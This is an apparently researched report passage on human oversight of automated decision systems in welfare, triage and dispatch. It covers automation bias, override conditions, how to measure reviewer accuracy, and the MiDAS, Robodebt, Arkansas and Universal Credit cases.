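Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their studies. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that even among studies where the system suggests one option and the person accepts or rejects it, results conflict on whether experts show automation bias. They attribute this to vague task descriptions, a lack of realistic context and too little testing with intended users. A student guessing at a stranger's medical data has little to go on except the recommendation, so her deference may be very weak evidence of how an experienced nurse would respond.

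Expertise seems to protect people from bad advice, but the confidence that comes with it can also lead them to dismiss good advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. However, Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Hiring more senior staff might therefore replace undue trust in the algorithm with undue distrust, which would explain why some nurses' overrides help and others' do harm in the same hospital.

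Heavy workloads can also have opposite effects. Ziadeh and Knoche describe some overloaded users who accept whatever the system recommends, and others who stop using it because it has complicated their work. They say that nobody yet understands why users respond one way or the other. One reason is probably how much time or how many resources it takes to follow the recommendation. Accepting a drafted refusal saves a caseworker time, whereas heeding a Copenhagen alert meant sending more vehicles, and dispatchers often ignored it.

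The effect of stakes is the hardest to judge from experiments, because no patient suffers if a physician gets a vignette wrong. Real consequences should make people more careful, as the findings on accountability suggest, but they could also make people more likely to follow the tool. If a nurse expects to be blamed for overriding the tool but not for following it, agreeing with it is safer for her even when it's wrong for the patient.

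Access to independent evidence probably explains more than any of these. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as a recommendation becomes harder to check. Clinicians who could read the heart tracing caught most of the computer's errors, and the child protection teams had heard the allegation before they saw a score. Access can't be the full explanation, since the radiologists could see the mammogram and still made mistakes. Evidence only helps someone who can interpret it confidently enough to disagree with the recommendation, and rating a mammogram is a difficult judgement.

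### Missing evidence on benefits caseworkers

None of these studies observed caseworkers deciding real benefit claims. The Dutch officials judged a hypothetical teacher, the child protection teams decided whom to investigate, and the judges had a defendant and lawyers in front of them. A caseworker who processes claims from a file knows less about the person affected than any of them did, and may have far more cases.

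The most important missing figure is how often caseworkers approve a wrong refusal that the system proposes, compared with how often they would have refused the same claim without its recommendation. Omission also matters, because caseworkers may stop noticing claimants who are getting too little if the system flags possible overpayments but not underpayments. Selective adherence needs testing on live decisions, where officials have no reason to suspect that a researcher is interested in the claimant's surname.

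Planting errors in real claims would be unethical, but an agency could learn much of the same by withholding the system's recommendation. For a random sample of claims, a second caseworker would decide without seeing the recommendation, and a specialist with access to the claimant would then establish the right answer. The agency could pay whenever either caseworker approved the claim, so no one would lose money by being in the study. If the caseworkers who saw the recommendation wrongly refused more people than those who didn't, the agency would know that they were passing on the system's mistakes.

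## What makes an override usable

A caseworker who spots a wrong refusal can prevent it only if she can change the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: the system must give the reviewer a way to intervene, and she must have enough information to judge its output, the power to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. She also needs time and a quick way to record the change.

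### Authority and fear

Some agencies limit how far reviewers can depart from a system's recommendation. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that recommends a level of care. Staff might be free to choose any level, or only to adjust the recommendation by a certain margin. If the system recommends 10 hours of home care a week for someone who needs 20, and the margin is 2 hours, a reviewer who sees the error can raise the recommendation only to 12.

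An override can be hard to use even when staff have full authority to make it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also says that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

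Reviewers may also hold back from overriding a recommendation without being told to, in case it proves right. A manager who judges overrides only by their outcome makes this worse, because even a good reviewer is sometimes wrong. If a nurse moves a man with chest pain up to level 2 and he turns out to have indigestion, the hospital should ask whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew. It should ask the same about nurses who accepted a recommended level that proved too low.

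Freedom from punishment doesn't guarantee good overrides. EDPS cites a study by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker whose office is under pressure to cut spending might do the same.

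### Avola and the cost of disagreeing

Caseworkers in one Dutch city assess welfare claims with Avola, a fixed-rule system that applies the eligibility laws. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the tool through the city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. According to the register, Avola only supports caseworkers, who make the final decision.

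One participant, a legal adviser at a civil-society organisation, pointed out that the register can't show the conditions under which caseworkers make their decisions. A caseworker may be short of time. If she departs from Avola's recommendation, she may have to write a report, and quality-assurance staff may check whether the departure was justified. Following the recommendation would involve neither. She formally has the same discretion in every case, but she would probably use it only when she felt sure enough to defend her decision in writing.

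An ombudsman employee said that Avola might work from out-of-date records. De Troya and colleagues reasoned from this that a caseworker who thinks Avola simply applies the law could miss such an error and refuse an eligible person. They did not observe or measure this effect. The study's eight participants were drawn from municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil-society organisations, and none was a caseworker.

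The city couldn't have said how often it happens either. Its impact assessment recorded no error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though it's hard to see how anyone knew that without counting them.

Requiring a reason for each override helps auditors and may prevent some careless or prejudiced overrides. The triage nurses in Taiwan also had to record a reason, and they still changed the level of about 18% of the children whom the computer had put at level 2. Choosing from a short list of reasons on the screen may discourage people much less than writing a report. Quality-assurance staff could also check accepted recommendations at the same rate as overrides, so that a caseworker couldn't avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the computer.

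### 2.1 minutes per case

If a reviewer has to clear 200 proposed decisions in a seven-hour shift, she has 2.1 minutes for each, with no breaks. In that time she has to open the file, read the evidence, compare it with the recommendation, and make and record her decision. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, she can do 42 in a shift, and the office needs five reviewers to clear all 200.

Requiring a written justification for each override leaves a reviewer less time to check cases. Suppose she has seven hours to review 200 recommendations, or 2.1 minutes each, and 10 of them are wrong. If she catches all 10 and each justification takes 10 minutes, she spends 100 minutes writing and has 1.6 minutes per case for everything else. The more errors she corrects, the further she falls behind. Choosing a reason from a list in 20 seconds would reduce the total from 100 minutes to just over three.

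Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to add staff as caseloads grow, not to reward speed, and to be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack people to oversee it in the long term. The average time per claim can be misleading, since many claims take a minute and a few take half an hour. A fixed time limit would most harm the review of complicated claims, where the system may be more likely to be wrong.

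A dispatcher must be able to override the system with a single action and leave any explanation until after the call. Adding staff won't give her more time on a call that has already started.

### Evidence and expertise

Giving reviewers more time helps little if they can only reread the data the system used. An agency can cut reviewers off from other evidence without meaning to, for example by showing them only the system's summary or by moving them to a back office with no way to contact claimants.

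A reviewer also has to know enough to interpret what she finds. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable chemotherapy in some cases, and its providers assumed that oncologists would notice. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. A benefits reviewer may know welfare law well and still not know how engineers turned it into the system's rules.

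Even qualified people miss many errors in text they are reviewing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

A better interface may improve speed more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of showing people the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. One interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. User feedback alone would probably have made it look like a success.

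### Which decisions get a second review

An office that doubts its first reviewers can have a second reviewer check their decisions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 decisions are refusals or cuts. Thirty of these are wrong, and 20 of the other decisions award too much or too little, for a total of 50 errors. The second reviewer spends 10 minutes on each case and corrects 60% of the errors she sees. These numbers are illustrative, and the table leaves out correct decisions that she wrongly changes.

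| Second review of | Cases | Hours | Wrong refusals and cuts corrected | Wrong awards corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 167 | 18 | 12 |
| Refusals and cuts only | 300 | 50 | 18 | 0 |
| Random 10% | 100 | 17 | about 2 | about 1 |

Reviewing only adverse decisions protects the people with the most to lose and takes less than a third of the time needed to review every decision. It misses claimants whose awards are too small, because the office counts those cases as successes. If the office has only 50 hours and reviews every decision, each case gets three minutes, and the reviewer is unlikely to keep correcting 60% of the errors.

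Reviewing a random sample of decisions does almost nothing for people whose cases are not in it, and EDPS adds that reviewers usually look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the office is wrong, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers who made no mistakes found five errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

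When software alone chooses which cases staff review, errors in the cases it doesn't flag go unreviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when ordinary review also continued. The simulation assumed that staff would correct 80% of the real errors the AI flagged, which may be optimistic given how many errors the physicians missed.

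It also matters whether the second reviewer judges the case independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their decision stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Using 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, the researchers calculated that this procedure would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in the usual way. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

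When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker procedure did worse than advice by about 12 points. People who disagreed with the advice they received mostly kept their own view, rejecting 80% of the wrong advice but adopting only 34% of the correct advice. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, a tiebreaker improves on advice only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements in the 10 datasets.

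A benefits system could easily fall below 47%. A caseworker who disagrees with the system because she has just phoned the claimant's employer is probably right, but a tiebreaker who reads only the file may side with the system. The tiebreaker should therefore see what the employer said but not what the caseworker concluded. If the caseworker and the system both rely on the same outdated record, their decisions will match and nobody else will look at the case.

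### Two offices with the same override rate

Two offices each handle 1,000 cases, and the system gets 50 wrong in each. Reviewers in each office override 50 recommendations, so both offices have an override rate of 5%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 47 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 | 47 |
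| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 94 |

Without review, each office would have made 50 wrong decisions. Office A's reviewers cut that number to 20, while Office B's raised it to nearly 100. Picking 50 cases at random would have caught two or three errors on average, so Office B's reviewers have shown no ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. That could mean the officers deferred too much, or that the system was usually right.

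Changes in the override rate are more useful. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop. A software update may have removed a common error, or a new manager may have started asking people to explain their overrides.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

An office can measure how often its reviewers catch an AI system's errors by planting wrong recommendations in cases where it knows the correct answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. An office that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

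Airport security uses a similar method, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could mix invented claims into the queue, provided it stops them before a payment or letter goes out. A dispatch centre should use simulated calls, because a false alert on a live call could harm someone.

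In a blind second decision, someone decides a real case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This avoids the artificiality of planted cases, and repeated disagreement is a good sign that something needs attention. But agreement doesn't prove that either decision was right. In Berger and colleagues' data, tiebreakers who hadn't seen the AI's advice agreed with it in more than half of the disagreements where it was wrong, so some cases seem to lead both people and software to the wrong answer.

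An outcome audit tries to establish the right decision by interviewing the claimant and checking with the employer, or by following a patient's hospital record. The office has to audit accepted recommendations as well as overrides. For the two offices above, auditing all 50 overrides and a random 200 of the accepted recommendations would be enough. Auditors would find 40 correct overrides and about 2 errors among the accepted cases in Office A, compared with 3 correct overrides and about 10 errors in Office B.

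Outcomes can mislead in medicine because treatment changes them. If a nurse raises a patient's urgency and doctors prevent a heart attack, her override may look unnecessary in the records.

#### Skill and threshold

A reviewer may override rarely because she can't recognise errors, or because she wants to be very sure before she acts. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to human oversight, separates the two. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Her decision threshold is how much evidence of an error she needs before she overrides. (Sensitivity in the medical sense depends on both.)

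*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard version of the model, in which the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An office can estimate it as

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

h is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, f is the share of correct ones she overrides, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Office A's reviewers score about 3.1 and Office B's about 0.1.

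The experts who checked the video ratings score about 1.1 for skill at telling errors from correct ratings. With the same skill but a stricter threshold for objecting, they would have caught about 20% of the errors and objected to about 2% of the correct ratings. In 1,000 cases with 50 errors, reviewers with that skill would correct 22 errors and overturn 95 correct recommendations at the original threshold, compared with 10 and 23 at the stricter one.

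Requiring a written report would probably push reviewers towards the stricter threshold without making them any better at recognising errors. That could be an improvement, because under the net-benefit formula the looser threshold does less harm only if missing an error is more than about six times as bad as overturning a correct recommendation. A wrong refusal of food assistance might well be that much worse than a wrong payment, but the agency should decide this openly rather than set the threshold indirectly through the paperwork it requires.

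*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates don't reveal whether an AI tool's design has changed how much evidence people require. An agency should therefore report h and f separately, and compare each before and after it changes the screen or the override rules.

### The EDPS checklist

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, and operators should do nothing else while supervising a system. They should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. The institution should record and analyse every override, and periodically test how staff decide without the system. EDPS also recommends planting errors, having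 more than one person decide independently when the stakes are high, and auditing a sample of logs, such as 10%.

It is particularly important that someone can stop a fixed-rule system like Avola while engineers fix a faulty rule, because correcting one claim leaves the same error in all the others.

The checklist cites no evidence for individual measures, and the support for them is uneven. Independent judgement is among the best supported. Besides Berger and colleagues' results, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment in which wrong advice swayed people less if they had made their own judgement first. Planted errors clearly work for measuring how well caseworkers detect mistakes. It is less certain that they keep caseworkers alert, since the evidence for that comes from X-ray screening, a very different job. Research on mental workload and automation bias supports limiting the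 caseload but doesn't establish what the limit should be.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent. EDPS cites research in which showing trainees the system's failures reduced automation bias, but a 20-hour course did not protect physicians from errors planted in ChatGPT's output. EDPS also wants systems to display confidence scores, but these made almost no difference to whether Swedish dispatchers followed the advice.

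Support for stop-the-line authority, protection from reprisal, rotating staff between tasks and rest periods after distressing decisions comes mainly from expert judgement. There don't seem to be any trials of these measures in dispatch, triage or benefits. It is clear without a trial that Polish advisers couldn't override the system when their managers had forbidden it. Removing the ban would make overrides possible, but an office would still have to measure whether they were right.

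EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible performance indicators. An office that made override frequency a target could meet it by overturning correct recommendations, as Office B did. Error detection rate is a much better indicator, provided the office also tracks the correct recommendations its reviewers overturn.

### Working without the system

Stopping the system creates an outage, so a supervisor who knows her office can't cope without it will hesitate to stop it, even if her job description clearly allows it. The checklist doesn't cover how staff should work while the system is down.

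If deciding a claim by hand takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who normally approves 200 drafted decisions in a shift will complete 21, and the backlog will grow by 179 claims per caseworker per day. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't provide timely oversight and decisions are delayed. The agency would then pay some people who turn out not to qualify, and it should tell claimants in advance whether it will ask for the money back. Triage nurses can go back to assigning levels themselves. Dispatchers can follow their written protocols and send an ambulance when in doubt, as long as enough ambulances are free.

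Manual fallbacks need people who can still do the work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had relied on automated systems they didn't fully understand and were poorly prepared to fly manually when those systems failed. It is much less clear how quickly dispatchers or caseworkers lose their skills, so a deployer has to test its own staff.

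Having staff decide some cases without the recommendation keeps them in practice and gives the office a baseline for measuring the system's influence. The office should choose those cases at random, since staff might otherwise pick the easy ones. If each takes 20 minutes, deciding 1 case in 20 this way would take 200 minutes of the caseworker's 420-minute shift, while 1 in 100 would take 40 minutes.

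## Benefits systems that acted without an effective check

Three of the best-documented failures in public benefits happened in Michigan, Australia and Arkansas. In each case, the system applied fixed rules written by people, not a trained model. Each agency still employed staff who could have noticed the errors, but it had either taken the decision away from them or given them little reason to question it.

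### Michigan: fraud findings by default

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and used it until August 2015 to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The most detailed account of how it worked is *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants.

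MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with the wages their employers filed each quarter. The agency asked employers to break the total down by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, so a man who lost his job halfway through and then claimed benefits seemed to have been working the whole time. One plaintiff's notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits back, plus a penalty of $18,824. (She later admitted fraud in a consent judgment while bankrupt, so her case doesn't prove that she owed nothing.)

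The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. If they chose "I needed the money", the system found them guilty of intentional fraud, even if they had just denied giving false information on purpose. It did the same if they didn't reply within 10 days by email or 14 days by post. Federal monitors found that most of the fraud cases they reviewed were automatic findings against people who hadn't returned the form.

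Many people probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS went back through six years of claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before. The emails directed them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the system kept sending mail to the same address. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the agency could take the person's tax refunds and part of their wages, with a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit noted that the agency took this money from the plaintiffs still in the case months or years after the finding.

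Staff could have stopped a case at almost any stage, because they could do everything except generate the questionnaire. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions. The court record is less clear. The plaintiffs first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review, then dropped that claim and argued that the review was cursory. Staff who decided cases applied the same if-then rules as the software. In one case, an employee opened an investigation and typed in answers that the man under investigation had written two years earlier. About four hours later, the system closed the investigation with findings of fraud. An examiner later swore that she had decided the case herself.

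The agency had automated these decisions partly to overcome its staff's doubts. A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance may have been the agency's best safeguard. Penalties and interest from fraud findings went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This gave managers no financial reason to look for false findings, though it doesn't show that they tolerated them for the revenue.

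#### How often MiDAS was wrong

Accounts of MiDAS give several error rates, which cover different cases.

| Fraud findings reversed | Cases covered | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Findings that claimants appealed | State auditor, February 2016 |
| 93% | Some of the findings made by the computer alone | The agency, 2016 |
| 85% | 40,195 findings made by the computer alone, never appealed | The agency, August 2017 |
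| 44% | 22,589 findings also referred to an investigator, never appealed | The agency, August 2017 |

*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the auditor's figure that only 8% of appealed findings were upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so that figure can't be applied to everyone who received a finding. The well-known 93% figure appears to come from an early batch of about 20,000 cases decided by computer.

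The last two rows are the most useful because they cover every unappealed finding from the period. They come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By these figures, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The agency has also estimated that only 14.8% of all the findings might have been fully automatic, which is hard to reconcile with its own count of 40,195 fully automatic findings.

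A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said in its defence that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Its reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, whether or not the claimant had committed fraud. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't support when it looked again, which is still bad given that the accusations carried a fourfold penalty.

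Having an investigator may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the system may also have sent investigators a different kind of case. Even 44% is a terrible result for a process that included a human check. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain the 44%. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part. In 72% of those, the original finding rested on wages averaged over the quarter, and the staff who checked the case had passed on the error this rule produced. In another 15%, reviewers got new information by contacting the claimant, which someone could have tried before making the accusation.

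#### How it came to light, and who got paid

The errors surfaced first in appeals. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That same month, claimants sued state officials in federal court. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August, and in November the US Department of Labor reported that the state had broken federal law, partly by deciding intent without any staff assessing it. Newspaper requests for records later revealed another fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import glitch that often left the system without the information it needed to decide cases.

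The final review covered 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million to those whose findings it had reversed. A separate $20 million settlement for a smaller group, announced in the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), received final court approval in January 2024. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that it covered only people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, and whose money the state first took on or after a cut-off date. Michigan Public's later *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* gives a figure of 3,000 people, which would make the average payment about $6,700 before lawyers' fees. It also reports that more than 1,000 of the people MiDAS accused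 declared bankruptcy.

### Australia: Robodebt

Michigan averaged income over one quarter at a time, while Robodebt averaged it over a whole year. Australian claimants had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes how the Department of Human Services took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

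In this simplified example, with invented amounts and rules, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for those fortnights. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

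| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Correct payment | $500 | $75 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The formula produces a debt of $5,525 even though she followed every rule. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and people on benefits often have irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, adds that students were especially exposed because the academic year straddles two tax years. Averaging can also hide real debts. If a man claimed all year under the same invented rules and failed to report $300 in every other fortnight, his average would be $150 and the formula would find no debt.

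An official could have caught this simply by obtaining the woman's payslips before raising a debt, since they would have shown that she earned nothing in the weeks she claimed. The scheme left her to obtain them herself. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, identifies the lack of human decision-makers as what made Robodebt a form of automated decision-making. People instead had to deal with what the government first called its "Online Compliance Intervention". The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so claimants had to disprove a debt for which the department had no real evidence. Someone who had lost the payslips from a job four years earlier could do little to disprove it.

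The failure to stop the scheme is harder to explain, because many people knew about the problem. Carney notes that data the government already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes. By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to Australian financial regulator APRA's overview of the inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A tribunal also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records. The department kept using the formula for everyone else until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. That month, the Federal Court made an order in a test case that treated such a debt as legally irrational.

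Carney puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 raised the cost to A$2.4 billion. The debts had no lawful basis, although a proper calculation might have shown that some of these people did owe money. Some people took out loans or used credit cards to pay. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

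The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The first is to provide a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The second is that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Many of the other recommendations concern people. For example, agencies should consult frontline staff when designing a programme, respond to their feedback, and bring tribunal rulings that raise serious legal questions to the attention of senior officials. The emphasis on people seems right, since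 anyone who worked through an example on paper could see the flaw.

### Arkansas: care hours by formula

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for help with washing, dressing and other daily tasks so that disabled and frail older people can live at home. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. After that, the nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, but a formula called Resource Utilization Groups used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. This account comes from *ARChoices*, a client guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, so it presents the claimants' side.

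The nurse was in the person's home and well placed to see that the hours wouldn't be enough, but she could no longer change them. She could affect the result only through the answers she recorded, without knowing how the formula would use them. The state's top official for the programme and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand the 16-page formula either and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. The department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours.

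The state had a reason for removing nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. People with the same needs should get the same care, which can't be guaranteed if their hours depend on which nurse visits. When a judge barred the formula in 2018, a federal official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. But consistency doesn't require a formula with no exceptions. The state could have asked for a rule that let nurses depart from the formula within limits, with a written reason, as Taiwan's triage nurses do.

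About 4,000 people, or 47% of those in the programme, had their hours cut, according to the department's May 2016 review. Some of these cuts may have been justified, so the figure is not an error rate. Others in the programme gained hours, and the department said in court that it didn't regularly keep statistics on who had lost care. Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid in the following year had been receiving 40 hours a week or more and had lost 20% to 60% of them. Their losses were probably larger than average, since they had sought a lawyer's help. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs, who had profound physical disabilities, alleged an average cut of 43%.

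Evidence of errors emerged during a federal trial in 2016, when the department's software and the founder of the formula produced different results for the same client. A vendor had turned the 16 pages into code, and someone had evidently made a mistake in the code or in applying the formula. It's not clear who would have compared the two results without the lawsuit.

The state court barred the formula in May 2018 because the department had failed to give the public proper notice of how significant the change was. The court did not rule on the formula's accuracy, so the department could bring it back by adopting it properly, and legislators soon approved a new rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that the chairman of the committee approved it while telling disabled residents that it was "not the system we want". Kevin De Liban, the Legal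 Aid lawyer in the state case, later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, which helps explain why that report discusses how far reviewers can depart from a recommended level of care.

### What carries over to trained models

Errors in a fixed rule can be easier to find and challenge than errors in a trained model. Anyone who can read Robodebt's formula can find the flaw, and a ruling against averaging in one case applies to every debt that depends on it. The Australian government ignored this for years, but lawyers could still make the argument. A trained model may have no single faulty step. If a claimant proves that her risk score was wrong, that reveals little about the next claimant's score, so an agency has to look for patterns across many cases. Arkansas suggests that the difference isn't absolute, since officials there found 16 pages of rules almost as opaque as a model.

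Other lessons from MiDAS apply more directly to AI models. The system harmed people largely because of how it treated those who didn't reply, and an agency could attach the same default to a model's alert as easily as to a wage cross-check. Michigan's staff relied on much the same data as the computer, and so would a caseworker who sees only a model's score and the file behind it.

In all three cases, the agency also lacked routine figures on how often the system was wrong, or didn't act on the warnings it had. These failures matter more with a trained model, because its errors will look less alike. Journalists eventually notice when thousands of people are given the same kind of absurd debt, but a model that wrongly flags a few hundred people with unusual work histories could go unnoticed for much longer.

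### A live test on Universal Credit

Most of the systems that agencies are adding now do not make the decision themselves. In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a trained model to help choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review, as reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. These Targeted Case Reviews check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount.

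DWP says that a member of staff will always decide each selected case, and that the model won't decide whether anyone's payment changes or their claim closes. This differs from MiDAS. The department also says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments, but that figure covers the whole review programme and isn't evidence that the model chooses cases well. IBTimes UK reports no results from the test. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's top civil servant, said it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected.

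Selecting a claim for review is itself a decision that affects the claimant. Someone whose claim is correct may have to find bank statements, take a call during working hours and worry about rent until the review ends. If they miss a deadline and the department suspends their payment, they lose money even though no one has found an error. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

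A good model could reduce that burden. If it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21% to 30%, staff could find the same 21 errors with 70 reviews instead of 100, and the number of people with correct claims who are reviewed would fall from 79 to 49. But the department could also keep doing 100 reviews, which would find 30 errors and put 70 people through a needless review. The government would then save more, and claimants would benefit much less. The outcome depends on the target managers set, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how much claimants would benefit.

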